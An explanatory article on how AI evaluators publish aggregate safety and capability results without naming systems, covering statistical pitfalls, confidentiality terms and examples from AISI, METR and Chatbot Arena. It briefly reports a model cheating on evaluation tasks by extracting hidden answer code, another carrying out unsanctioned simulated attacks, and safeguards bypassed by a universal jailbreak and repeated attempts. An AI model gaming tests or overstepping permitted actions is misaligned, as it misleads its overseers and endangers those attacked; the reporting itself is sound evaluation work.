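# Publishing aggregate AI safety and capability results without misleading comparisons or exposing proprietary systems

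## What is an aggregate report of AI test results, and why leave names out?

An aggregate report of AI test results summarises how several AI systems performed without naming the system behind each result. It consists of aggregate results, such as a mean, range, trend line or count, each covering several systems or companies. Government institutes, independent testing organisations and industry bodies publish these reports when they are not allowed to, or prefer not to, release results system by system. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* plots success rates on hacking and other tasks by model release date.

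An aggregate report can mislead readers by comparing groups that contain different systems or that evaluators tested differently. It can also expose the companies that supplied the systems. Only a handful of developers build the most advanced AI, so readers may be able to identify one of them from a figure meant to cover several.

### What a test produces

AI tests measure a system, which is an AI model together with its tools, instructions and safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop a system from helping with harmful requests, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon. The developer is the company or group that built the system, and the evaluator is the body that runs the tests or compiles the results. The same model can be part of several systems, and it may score far higher with a web browser and no safeguards than in the version the public uses.

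To test a model's hacking ability, an evaluator first chooses tasks, often "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find an item hidden in a target computer. The evaluator then puts the model in a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a scaffold as a set of tools, a prompting procedure and error handling. The evaluator next tries to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation, by rewriting prompts, adjusting settings, training the model further on similar tasks or working around its safeguards. The model then attempts each task, preferably several times, because the same prompt can produce different answers. The score is the share of attempts that succeed.

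Elicitation has no natural stopping point. The institute, which wrote its account before it took its present name in February 2025, said it was a long way from claiming to reach the ceiling that a well-motivated attacker could reach. It also left open how much effort to spend on each model when time is short, and what that does to comparisons between them. So a score is usually nearer to a floor than to the most a system can do, and two scores compare well only if the evaluator tried about equally hard with both. (A score can also come out too high, if the evaluator tunes its methods on the same tasks it later marks. The institute keeps the two sets of tasks apart for this reason.)

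Every score is also uncertain, because the tasks are a sample of those the evaluator might have set. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, gives the example of a system that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. A second system that answers 87 correctly may be no better. More tasks narrow the interval. When METR (2026), an American nonprofit that tests AI agents, enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the intervals around its estimates for recent systems became significantly narrower.

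Extra tasks do not settle what counts as a success, though. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it tried to estimate the system's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for the software tasks that the system completes half the time. The system often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours (interval 5 to 40) if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) if the cheating attempts were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these numbers robust. Any average that included this system would depend on which rule the evaluator had picked.

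### Forms of aggregate

Suppose an evaluator gives six AI systems from three developers the same 100 tasks. Some of the systems are "open", meaning anyone can download the model, and the rest are "closed". The scores in this example are invented.

| System | Developer | Released | Type | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | January | closed | 40 |
| Q | 2 | March | closed | 52 |
| R | 3 | April | open | 30 |
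| S | 1 | July | closed | 61 |
| T | 3 | September | open | 58 |
| U | 2 | November | closed | 83 |

The mean is 54. It uses every score but doesn't show how far apart they are. Six systems that each solved 54 tasks would have the same mean, yet no system here solved exactly 54. The median, the midpoint of the ordered scores, is 55. Extreme scores have little effect on it, which is useful if one result is a fluke but not if the top score is what matters. If system U had solved 99 tasks, the mean would have risen to almost 57 and the median would not have changed.

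A range, here 30 to 83, shows only the lowest and highest scores. The best-so-far line shows the highest score any tested system has reached by each date. It rises from 40 in January to 52 in March, 61 in July, and 83 in November. This line suits readers who want to know how fast the most capable AI is improving. Developer 3 does not appear on it because neither of its systems ever held the lead. Both forms are a problem for an evaluator who wants to protect names, because the ends of a range and the steps of a best-so-far line are the exact scores of single systems.

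Group means show that the closed systems score 15 points higher on average than the open ones, 59 versus 44. They don't show that system T, which is open, beat two of the four closed systems, or that the open average is based on only two results. A count shows only how many systems met a threshold. Here, four of the six solved more than half the tasks. Systems Q and U contribute equally to that count, although Q passed the halfway mark by two tasks and U by 33. The 95% interval for Q runs from about 42 to 62, so a new set of similar tasks could easily change the count.

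These figures don't include the scaffold, the elicitation or the number of attempts behind each score, so the evaluator has to state those separately.

### Why evaluators leave names out

Printing the whole table would avoid most of these losses, but a contract often prevents this. Evaluators do much of their testing before a system's release, when only the developer can grant access, and developers attach confidentiality terms to that access. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers' practices in late 2025. Anthropic and xAI let outside testers publish after a company review that could lead to redactions. OpenAI required evaluators to get approval before publishing results from pre-release testing, but not results from their own tests of the released model. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, required no approval once a model was released.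 Google DeepMind did not name its outside testers, and its own staff wrote the reports. The institute found no mention of outside testing for the Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba models it considered.

These terms protect the developer, and they also bind evaluators who name the system. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review covered only confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. METR also says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. If a contract forbids an evaluator to link a result to a company, the evaluator may be able to publish that result only as part of an aggregate.

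The contracts mostly protect trade secrets. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the public version of its GPT-5 report left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said none of this material affected the conclusions. Before a model is released, even a test result can be a secret, because competitors could learn from it how good the model is and roughly when to expect it.

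METR's confidentiality policy, as described in February 2026, sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. The strictest level covers an unreleased model's capabilities, the timing of its evaluation and the identity of its developer. Only the researchers on that evaluation can see the model's output. Everyone at METR refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. The AI Security Institute uses one codename for each main company and another for each pre-release test. These precautions have a practical basis. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed the organisation's systems, though METR believed they reached nothing sensitive.

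Keeping test details secret also protects people outside the industry. Attackers could use a full account of how an evaluator broke a system's safeguards to do it again, and if the report named the system, they would know where the method works. Evaluators also need secrecy, because questions that leak into training data no longer measure ability. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) treats secrecy as a problem of mutual privacy, in which developers guard their systems and evaluators guard their unpublished tests. Removing system names doesn't protect the tests, so evaluators who want to protect their questions have to withhold them.

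Developers also have reason to dislike rankings. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies by name, from C+ for Anthropic down to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and announced that xAI had dropped from fourth place to seventh. It did aggregate the reviewers, publishing the average of seven reviewers' grades and keeping each reviewer's own grades confidential. The grades concern safety practices, but a named table of test scores would invite the same headlines. The risk that rankings mislead the public is a weak argument for removing names, because evaluators could keep the names and print confidence intervals. These would show that systems S and T in the invented table, at 61 and 58, are statistically indistinguishable, even though a league table would put one above the other.

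The last reason is that evaluators need continued access to models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside access to the most advanced systems still depends on the developer's discretion, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. METR takes no funding from AI companies, but it relies on them for access and for large amounts of free use of their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 past model evaluations up to September 2026. METR carried out 12 in partnership with developers, and the other three concerned DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

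Because of this dependence, leaving out a name can serve both the evaluator and the developer, while the public benefits only if the access leads to evidence it would not otherwise get. The dependence does not show that any evaluator has softened a result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators and developers agree on access rights before a review begins, which would make it harder for a developer to restrict access after an unwelcome finding. Evaluators with such agreements would have less reason to withhold names to preserve good relations.

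### What evaluators should share

The Canadian guidance, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, treats openness as the default. It asks evaluators to state, at a minimum, the purpose of a test and the kind of use it is meant to represent, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits and statistical uncertainty of the results, and any conflict of interest. But it advises them to withhold datasets with dangerous content, findings from adversarial testing that could help an attacker, and test questions that might end up in training data. Instead of publishing a dangerous dataset, an evaluator can explain how it built and checked the questions and perhaps supply harmless made-up examples.

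How much to reveal depends on the audience. The public gets what it needs to understand a result, governments and other trusted bodies can receive more under controls, and the developer may need every detail of a weakness to fix it.

The guidance does not list the system's name among the things to withhold. Most of its reasons for secrecy concern the design of the test, and evaluators are expected to report the model version by default. By this standard, an evaluator who publishes only aggregates should give readers a reason, which will usually be a contract or the developer's commercial interests.

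Other official advice does not settle the matter. The AI Security Institute's account of a discussion among government institutes lists as an open question what evaluators should share. The best-practice document that the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) published for the international network of such institutes covers automated tests. It excludes safeguard testing, most of the problems specific to testing agents, and the interpretation of results.

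An evaluator preparing an aggregate report therefore has to give readers enough detail to judge whether a comparison is fair, but too little for anyone to identify a single developer's system. Readers can learn little from the 15-point gap between closed and open systems in the invented table until they know how many systems each group contains, when those systems were released, and what scaffold and elicitation each received. But each of these facts also narrows down which systems could have been tested. If the evaluator discloses that the open group consists of two systems, released in April and September, anyone who follows the industry can probably name both.

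Even a little information can reveal confidential details. METR warns its staff against confirming that they lack access to a model, because ruling out one model helps others infer which ones they can access. It also asks them not to say, outside official communications, that no lab is close to being able to do a given task. Coming from someone who tests unreleased models, that remark would disclose something about all of those models, even without naming a lab.

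## How have evaluators published results without naming systems?

Evaluators can withhold names either by reporting each system's results separately under a code or by merging the results of many systems into a trend or an average. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has done both. In May 2024, it published results for five systems under colour labels. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 systems and labels none of them. AISI has named systems in many other publications, including some about the same kinds of hacking test.

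### An early trend and five colours

In February 2024, three months after its launch, AISI published its first trend that did not name the systems tested. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) reported that the accuracy of a set of language models on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. A score of 60% on 101 questions has a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 70%, so chance cannot explain the rise. But AISI did not say how many systems it had tested or how it chose them, so the two figures might compare the best system of each year, the average of several, or successive versions from one company.

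In the same document, AISI said it aims to release a select portion of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It did not mention the names of systems in this publication rule.

Three months later AISI published its first technical results, from tests of five language models that major companies had already released. It called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders didn't know the models' real names or whether the institute had the latest versions.

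AISI reported each system's results separately under its colour. On software tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour, Purple and Blue succeeded 20–40% of the time and Green less than 10%. On more than 600 chemistry and biology questions, most of the systems did about as well as human experts, but Green was slightly weaker and Yellow more often gave incomplete answers. When AISI asked harmful questions without trying to get around the safeguards, most systems rarely complied, but Green complied with up to 28% of the questions in one private set. An average of the five systems would have hidden the fact that the one with the weakest software results was also unusually likely to answer harmful questions.

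AISI stated its test conditions. A system had three attempts at each hacking challenge and passed if any attempt succeeded, a more generous rule than averaging the attempts. It could use up to 300,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) on a short software task and 10 million on a long one. Coverage was uneven, with only Purple, Green and Blue in the software results and Yellow missing from the safeguard results. AISI said it had focused some tests on the most capable systems, so a missing colour can hint at how capable that system is.

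The text is also inconsistent about whether Green attempted the long software tasks. If AISI had named the system, other researchers could have run similar tasks on it. The developers had more information than the public because AISI sent each of them detailed findings on its own system. Each company could presumably recognise its own colour and study the results of four unnamed competitors.

All five systems were already in public use, so the colours cannot have been meant to protect secrecy before release, and AISI gave no other reason for them. AISI disclosed far less about unreleased systems. Its *Fourth progress report*, published the same day, mentions that it had tested a system before release but gives no results from that test.

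### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI had tested 16 systems by November 2024. Its *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* explained that it could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that it shared results mainly with government and AI companies until late 2025. It then decided that AI was progressing so fast that the public needed to see data. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that ministers and officials will use the Trends Report to inform policy, so its trend lines may influence decisions as well as public debate.

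The AI Security Institute says the report is meant to illustrate high-level trends, not to compare particular models or developers. Many of its charts plot performance against release dates, often with a line showing the best result so far. In one chart, the best systems completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a human at least an hour in late 2023, and 42% by mid-2025. For hacking tasks at "apprentice" level, the rate rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50%. The PDF edition also labels some points as "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and others as "non-reasoning".

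A best-so-far line suits that aim, although each step reveals one system's score. Several other charts in the report show individual results rather than trends. The systems' names are removed, as in 2024, but there is no lasting label such as "Green" that would let readers follow one system from chart to chart. One chart has a row for each system's results in an attack on a simulated computer network. Another shows the five systems that scored highest on tests of self-replication, meaning the ability to copy themselves to other computers. A third compares the safeguards of two systems released six months apart.

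Some of the biology and chemistry results compare systems with human experts instead of with each other. This avoids a ranking, but readers can easily misread the numbers. Experts answered 38% of the open-ended biology questions correctly, and the best systems beat them by about 60%, which means they answered 1.6 times 38%, or about 61%, of the questions correctly. A reader who added the two percentages would wrongly get 98%. On laboratory troubleshooting, experts scored 44%, so a score almost 90% higher is about 83%. Readers can do this conversion only because the institute prints the experts' scores.

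The institute also reported finding a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting past the safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system whose safeguards it tested. Because this result covers every system, anyone who knows that the institute tested a particular company's safeguards also knows the result for that company, even though the report doesn't name it.

Other questions can be answered without naming systems. Using data from a public competition, the institute asked whether more capable systems resist attacks better. It found that differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how often attacks succeeded (R² = 0.097). That answers a policy question about systems in general, although a company's customers would still want to know how well the system they use resists attacks.

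### What the appendix tells readers

The appendix covers repeats, error bars, dates and access. Unless a caption says otherwise, the AI Security Institute ran every task ten times on each system. The error bars show the standard error of the mean, which is the standard deviation of a system's success rates across all tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

If a system attempts 100 tasks and the standard deviation is 0.4, the standard error is 0.04, so the bar extends 4 percentage points above and below the score. A 95% interval would extend about 8 points each way. Readers used to 95% intervals may think the results are more precise than they are, and two systems whose bars do not overlap may still be indistinguishable. The institute warns against reading much into small differences. Its bars cover only the uncertainty in a single system's score, not how a trend might change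 if the institute had tested other systems.

The dates on the charts can also mislead. Developers often update a model after its release, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. The charts date each model by its first release, but for some models released before 2025 the institute tested a later checkpoint. If that checkpoint was better than the original, the chart makes the early system look stronger than it was and progress since then look slower. The institute says it may be underestimating the pace of progress for this reason.

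The report may also understate how capable the systems are, because the institute often could not train a model further on similar tasks, did not give systems as much computing power as they could use, and did not always build a scaffold for the particular system. These limits apply to the report as a whole, and readers cannot tell which systems came closest to their best performance.

The disclosure about access has the same weakness. The institute tested some systems before their public release, or with different safeguards from the public version, but does not mark them on the charts. Some points may therefore show results for a version that no customer ever used. Marking them would have helped readers, but would also have revealed which companies gave early access and when.

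The institute withholds details of its high-risk tasks so that nobody can misuse them. For example, it labels three laboratory procedures Protocol A, B and C and gives only the field of each. It gives the total number of systems but does not list them or say how many came from each developer.

When a trend is published without naming systems, readers depend heavily on its definitions, and here the definition of "apprentice" is inconsistent. The summary says "apprentice-level" hacking tasks correspond to less than a year of experience, but the glossary says an apprentice has one to three years. The inconsistency doesn't affect the rise from 9% to 50%, but the 50% is more alarming if the tasks require one to three years of experience.

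### The updates came with names

AISI planned to publish regular editions of the report. In late November 2026, its blog index listed no second edition, and the newest post was from 26 October. AISI had instead updated some of the findings in separate posts that named the systems.

In the trends report, the institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that systems could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. Two months later, its internal estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported this figure in May 2026 and added that two newer systems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded even that trend. Some of the difference between the two estimates may come from their starting dates, since the newer one starts in late 2024, while the trends report describes growth since early 2023.

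The May post includes a check that would also work without naming systems. Using only systems older than Mythos Preview, AISI recalculated the doubling time with each system left out in turn and got results between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single system was responsible for the trend. The trends report gives no such range for its eight-month estimate.

Names make it easier to state the conditions for each system. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported results on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best system, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Beneath the chart, AISI listed the number of runs and the tokens per run for each of nine named systems. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's older GPT-4o each had ten runs, but Mythos Preview's runs had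 up to 100 million tokens and GPT-4o's had only 10 million, so readers can see that the comparison is uneven. An evaluator could print the same list with codes in place of names, but the trends report has no such list.

A system's name may not identify exactly what was tested, because it can cover more than one version. When AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, the system completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack, which the earlier checkpoint had never completed, in three of ten.

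AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) names the systems behind one estimate but not those behind another. It estimates that two open systems, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are four to seven months behind the frontier, based on the closed systems they matched, which it also names. For comparison, it gives a gap of six to ten months from AISI's internal tests in 2025, without naming any of the systems behind that range. Readers can check the newer estimate against the named systems' release dates, but they can't check the older one, and the claim that the gap has narrowed depends on both.

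The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, in December 2025. AISI had found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on short hacking tasks. Because both institutes named their comparison systems, readers can see that the results rest on different comparisons and need not conflict.

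### What decides whether a system is named?

Whether a system has been released does not determine whether evaluators name it. In May 2024, AISI published results for five public systems without naming them. Six months later, it named Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it published a test that it and its US counterpart had carried out before the system's release. The two institutes did the same for OpenAI's o1 that December. AISI did not simply become more open over time either, since its trends report, published a year after these posts, left systems unnamed.

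AISI also names systems when the results are unflattering. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI systems, and put the system's name in the headline. By April 2026 AISI was already showing results for Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems on the same chart, though reluctance to compare companies might explain why the 2024 and 2025 publications left systems unnamed.

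Whether evaluators name systems may depend more on what the test measures. The named comparisons from 2026 mostly concern hacking ability. The trends report gives no names when it compares how long different companies' safeguards held out against expert attackers, perhaps to avoid pointing attackers to the weakest product. This concern is weaker for open systems, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. AISI did name DeepSeek V4-Pro when it reported that the model sometimes refused hacking tasks and that a few repeated attempts were enough to get past the refusals.

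AISI most likely decides whether to name systems test by test, based on the terms of its access. Open systems require no permission. For a closed system, one agreement is enough to publish one named evaluation. A retrospective on more than 30 systems may fall under many agreements, some made before anyone had such a report in mind. If one developer refused, AISI would have to either leave out that developer's system, which could distort the trend, or show it as an anonymous point among named ones, which would draw attention to it. Removing every name avoids both problems. This is an inference, since AISI does not explain the choice in either of its main publications that leave systems unnamed.

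### Joint tests and industry-wide reports

Governments also test systems together. AISI and its US counterpart have named the systems they tested jointly, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 to the Chinese open system Kimi K3 in July 2026. The wider international network of government institutes has had a different aim. AISI described the network's July 2025 joint exercise, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking by AI agents, as a way to improve testing methods. For that purpose, a system's name matters less than whether institutes in different countries get the same result from the same test.

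METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, describes the nonprofit's plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each partner company and combine these assessments into public reports on the whole industry.

The table compares the main AISI publications.

| Publication | Systems | Labels | Form of results | Conditions stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, microbiology trend, February 2024 | Not stated | None | Accuracy at start and end of a two-year period | Number of questions |
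| AISI, first technical results, May 2024 | 5 | Colours | Separate results for each system | Attempts, runs, token limits, scaffold |
| AI Security Institute, trends report, December 2025 | More than 30 | No names; some points marked by type | Best-so-far lines, a doubling time, comparisons with experts, some unnamed individual results | Usually 10 runs; error bars; early access or different safeguards for some systems, not identified |
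| AISI, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 9 in the network attack chart | Names | Average steps completed by each system | Runs and token limits for each system |
| AISI, pace of hacking progress, May 2026 | A small number, not stated | Names | Doubling time and task length for each system | Token limit, simple scaffold, effect of leaving out any one system |
| AISI, open and closed systems, July 2026 | 2 open systems and several closed ones | Names for 2026, none for 2025 | Gap in months | Attempts and token limits for 2026; release period of the open systems for 2025 |

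## When does an average over several AI systems mislead?

An average over several AI systems depends on which systems are in the group and how much each one counts. It can fall while every system improves, and it can rise because a weak system dropped out. Readers would notice such changes in a table that named each system, but they can't detect them from a single mean unless the evaluator also reports which systems joined or left and how much each one counted. The invented examples in this section assume that every system took the same test under the same conditions, since differences in testing can further distort a comparison or reverse it.

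### Newcomers and dropouts

Suppose three developers score 90, 88 and 86 on a safety test, for a mean of 88. A year later, each scores 2 points higher, and three developers new to the test score 60 each. The mean of all six is 75, 13 points lower than the year before, although no developer's score fell.

The 13-point fall combines a 2-point gain from the original developers' progress with a 15-point drop from adding the newcomers, who make up half the group and scored 30 points below the others' new mean of 90. An evaluator who publishes both numbers tells readers much more than one who publishes only the overall fall.

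The mean of 75 still correctly describes how safe the average developer now on the market is, but it is a mistake to read a change in the mean as a change in what developers do. This mistake can also make the industry seem to be improving when it isn't. If the three weaker developers declined to take part the following year, the mean would rise from 75 to 90 even if no developer had improved. Evaluators who depend on voluntary access are exposed to this problem because a developer that expects a poor result has a reason not to take part.

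A real example is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models. The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025, but the set of companies also changed, from 10 to 14 to 13. The 2025 edition added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and xAI tied for the lowest score, 14.

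But newcomers do not explain most of the fall. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores dropped between 2024 and 2025: Mistral by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2. These drops average 15.5 points, close to the fall of about 17 in the overall mean. The list omits any company that improved, so 15.5 overstates the typical change, but most of the companies scored in both years scored lower in 2025.

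Even those drops may not reflect less openness, because the researchers redesigned the indicators for 2025. They also changed how they gathered information, using only public information in 2023 but having companies submit reports in 2024. In those reports, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of that year's 21-point rise. In 2025 the researchers collected the information themselves for six companies that did not submit reports. Readers can trace the effects of these changes because the index names every company. From the three averages alone, they could conclude only that transparency had risen sharply and then fallen sharply.

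### Counting models or counting developers

Suppose one developer enters six models that each score 90, and three other developers each enter one model that scores 60. The mean over the nine models is 80. If the evaluator first averages each developer's models and then averages the four developers' scores, the result is 67.5.

The 80 is the expected score of a model picked at random from the test list, and the 67.5 is the expected score for a developer picked at random. Neither measures what a typical user gets. If the first developer had only a tenth of all users, the average weighted by use would be 63. The average over models is the easiest of these to change. If the first developer entered six more versions that also scored 90, that average would rise from 80 to 84 without the public being any safer.

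Repeated entries are common in AI data because evaluators often test one model at several settings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table behind its May 2026 comparison of open and closed models has at least five rows for Claude Opus 4.6, which differ in how much the model may reason before it answers. Each row lists the model's overall score of 155.3. Averaging five of these rows with one for GLM-5, an open model that scores 146.6, gives 153.8, while counting each model once gives 151.

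A best-so-far line does not depend on the choice of weights because it shows only the leading system, but it has a different problem.

### The best of many scores is partly luck

Suppose ten equally good systems would each solve 50% of all possible tasks of some kind. The evaluator tests each on a sample of tasks, with a standard error of 3 points, so some will score above 50% and some below. The highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors too high, or about 4.6 points, so the evaluator will typically report that the best system solves nearly 55%.

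The overstatement grows with the number of systems, though more and more slowly:

| Equally good systems tested | Average overstatement of the top score, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 6.7 |

If developers released these ten systems one after another, the best-so-far line would rise from about 50 to nearly 55 without any progress. Later results could not correct this rise, because a best-so-far line never goes down.

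The bias is largest when the ten systems are equally good. If one system is truly 15 points ahead, it will almost always come first, and its score will be about right on average. The bias is also smaller when every system attempts the same tasks, because an unusually easy set raises all the scores together and only luck specific to one system can put it first. Selection could therefore explain a step of a few points between one leader and the next, but it cannot explain the rises of around 40 points in the UK trends report. An evaluator can remove the bias by testing the leader again on fresh tasks and publishing the second score.

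### A leaderboard with unpublished scores

The same effect caused a public dispute over Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site scores the AI models from these votes using the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each one's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million of these contests and on 243 models from 42 providers.

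*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena at the same time, under anonymous labels, and that the public saw a score only for a version the developer chose to release. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March. The paper found none from academic labs. According to its conference abstract, one provider tested 27 versions and then released a model that took second place.

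Bradley-Terry assumes that a published score is an ordinary, unbiased measurement, but the highest of 27 scores is biased upward. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions with an average score of 1,200 raised the expected top score by about 50 points. (Their summary of findings gives about 100 points for 10 versions, which does not match the main text.) In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer could test several versions while the rival submitted only one.

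The researchers also tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard.

Arena, the organisation that runs the site, rejected much of the criticism. It said its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024, any developer could test models privately, and it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself. It pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped. It put the effect of selection at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and said the effect fades as new votes come in.

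The overlapping intervals confirm that the gap between the copies was luck, but a developer who may publish the higher of two scores still gains from that luck, so the criticism stands. The size of the effect is harder to settle. The intervals for the two copies extended about 20 points each way. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 10, and the best of 50 identical copies would score about 22 points too high. Arena's figure of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5, which requires roughly four times as many votes. The two sides may therefore disagree partly because they assume different numbers of votes when the developer chooses which score to publish.

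Arena's better argument, made in *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the leaderboard, is that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions. If one version is better, picking it helps users, and helping developers find it is part of a benchmark's job. That is right, but "better" here means better at winning votes on this site. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on more data from the site, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI, so the result does not show what would happen on the live leaderboard.

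Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, keeps a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after its release. This should reduce the bias from luck, although if the old votes still count, 3,000 new ones would only halve an 11-point error. Developers can still test several versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and to limit private versions, for example to three at a time. Without either change, readers cannot tell whether a score was a developer's only attempt or the best of 27.

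The two sides also argued over how much of the site's data went to open models, mostly because they disagreed about which models to call open. Arena accused the researchers of putting the share at 8.8% when its own statistics gave 40.9%. The low figure covers only "fully open-source" models, whose makers release more than the model itself. Singh and colleagues count models that people can merely download as a separate group, with 29.7% of the data. Together the two groups make up 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

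An evaluator that tests several checkpoints of a system and plots only the best one creates the same problem as the leaderboard. The evaluator can state how many checkpoints it tested without naming the system.

### How far behind are open models?

Comparisons between open and closed systems usually take the best system from each group and express the gap in months. In its trends report, the AI Security Institute measured how long it took for an open model to match a leading closed model after its release. The gap was four months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and languages. It was eight months on METR's time-horizon tasks, which the institute calls an upper bound.

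The institute suggests two explanations for the difference. Developers behind the leaders may tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or open models may struggle more with long tasks. In the first case, the four-month figure would understate their lag. In the second, both figures could be accurate because they measure different abilities. Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, which fits the first explanation.

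AISI's July 2026 estimated lag in hacking, four to seven months, combines two kinds of test. The lower end comes from short hacking tasks, where GLM-5.2 trailed by four months and DeepSeek V4-Pro by five. The upper end comes from a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in that simulation than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier, so its lag there must be longer than seven months, the top of the headline range.

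The three estimates differ partly because they cover different abilities. The trends report used models available by autumn 2025, while the hacking estimate concerns models from 2026, so some of the difference may be real change over time. An estimate also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for January to May 2026 when it counted an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. When it required the open model's score to be higher, the gap grew to six months for the same data and models.

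The gap between open and closed models also depends on when it is measured. If an open model released in May matches a closed model from January, the gap on that day is four months. If no better open model appears by September, the gap grows to eight months. AISI's method counts back from the open model's release, when the gap is smallest. Epoch averages the gap over every day of its period, so its figure also includes the months when the gap is growing.

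The average time open models take to match closed ones can also mislead if it leaves out closed models that haven't been matched yet. Suppose open models matched one closed model after three months and another after four, but still haven't matched a third after eight. The average for the two matched models is 3.5 months, which leaves out the model that has already taken the longest. The AI Security Institute marks unmatched models on its Artificial Analysis chart, so readers can at least see that they exist.

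Later estimates differ. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, put the gap at about 4.4 months in September 2026 using METR's data. That is roughly half the trends report's figure for the same kind of task, but the earlier figure was an upper bound, and Mozilla fitted its estimate to newer data. Mozilla also campaigns for open models. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

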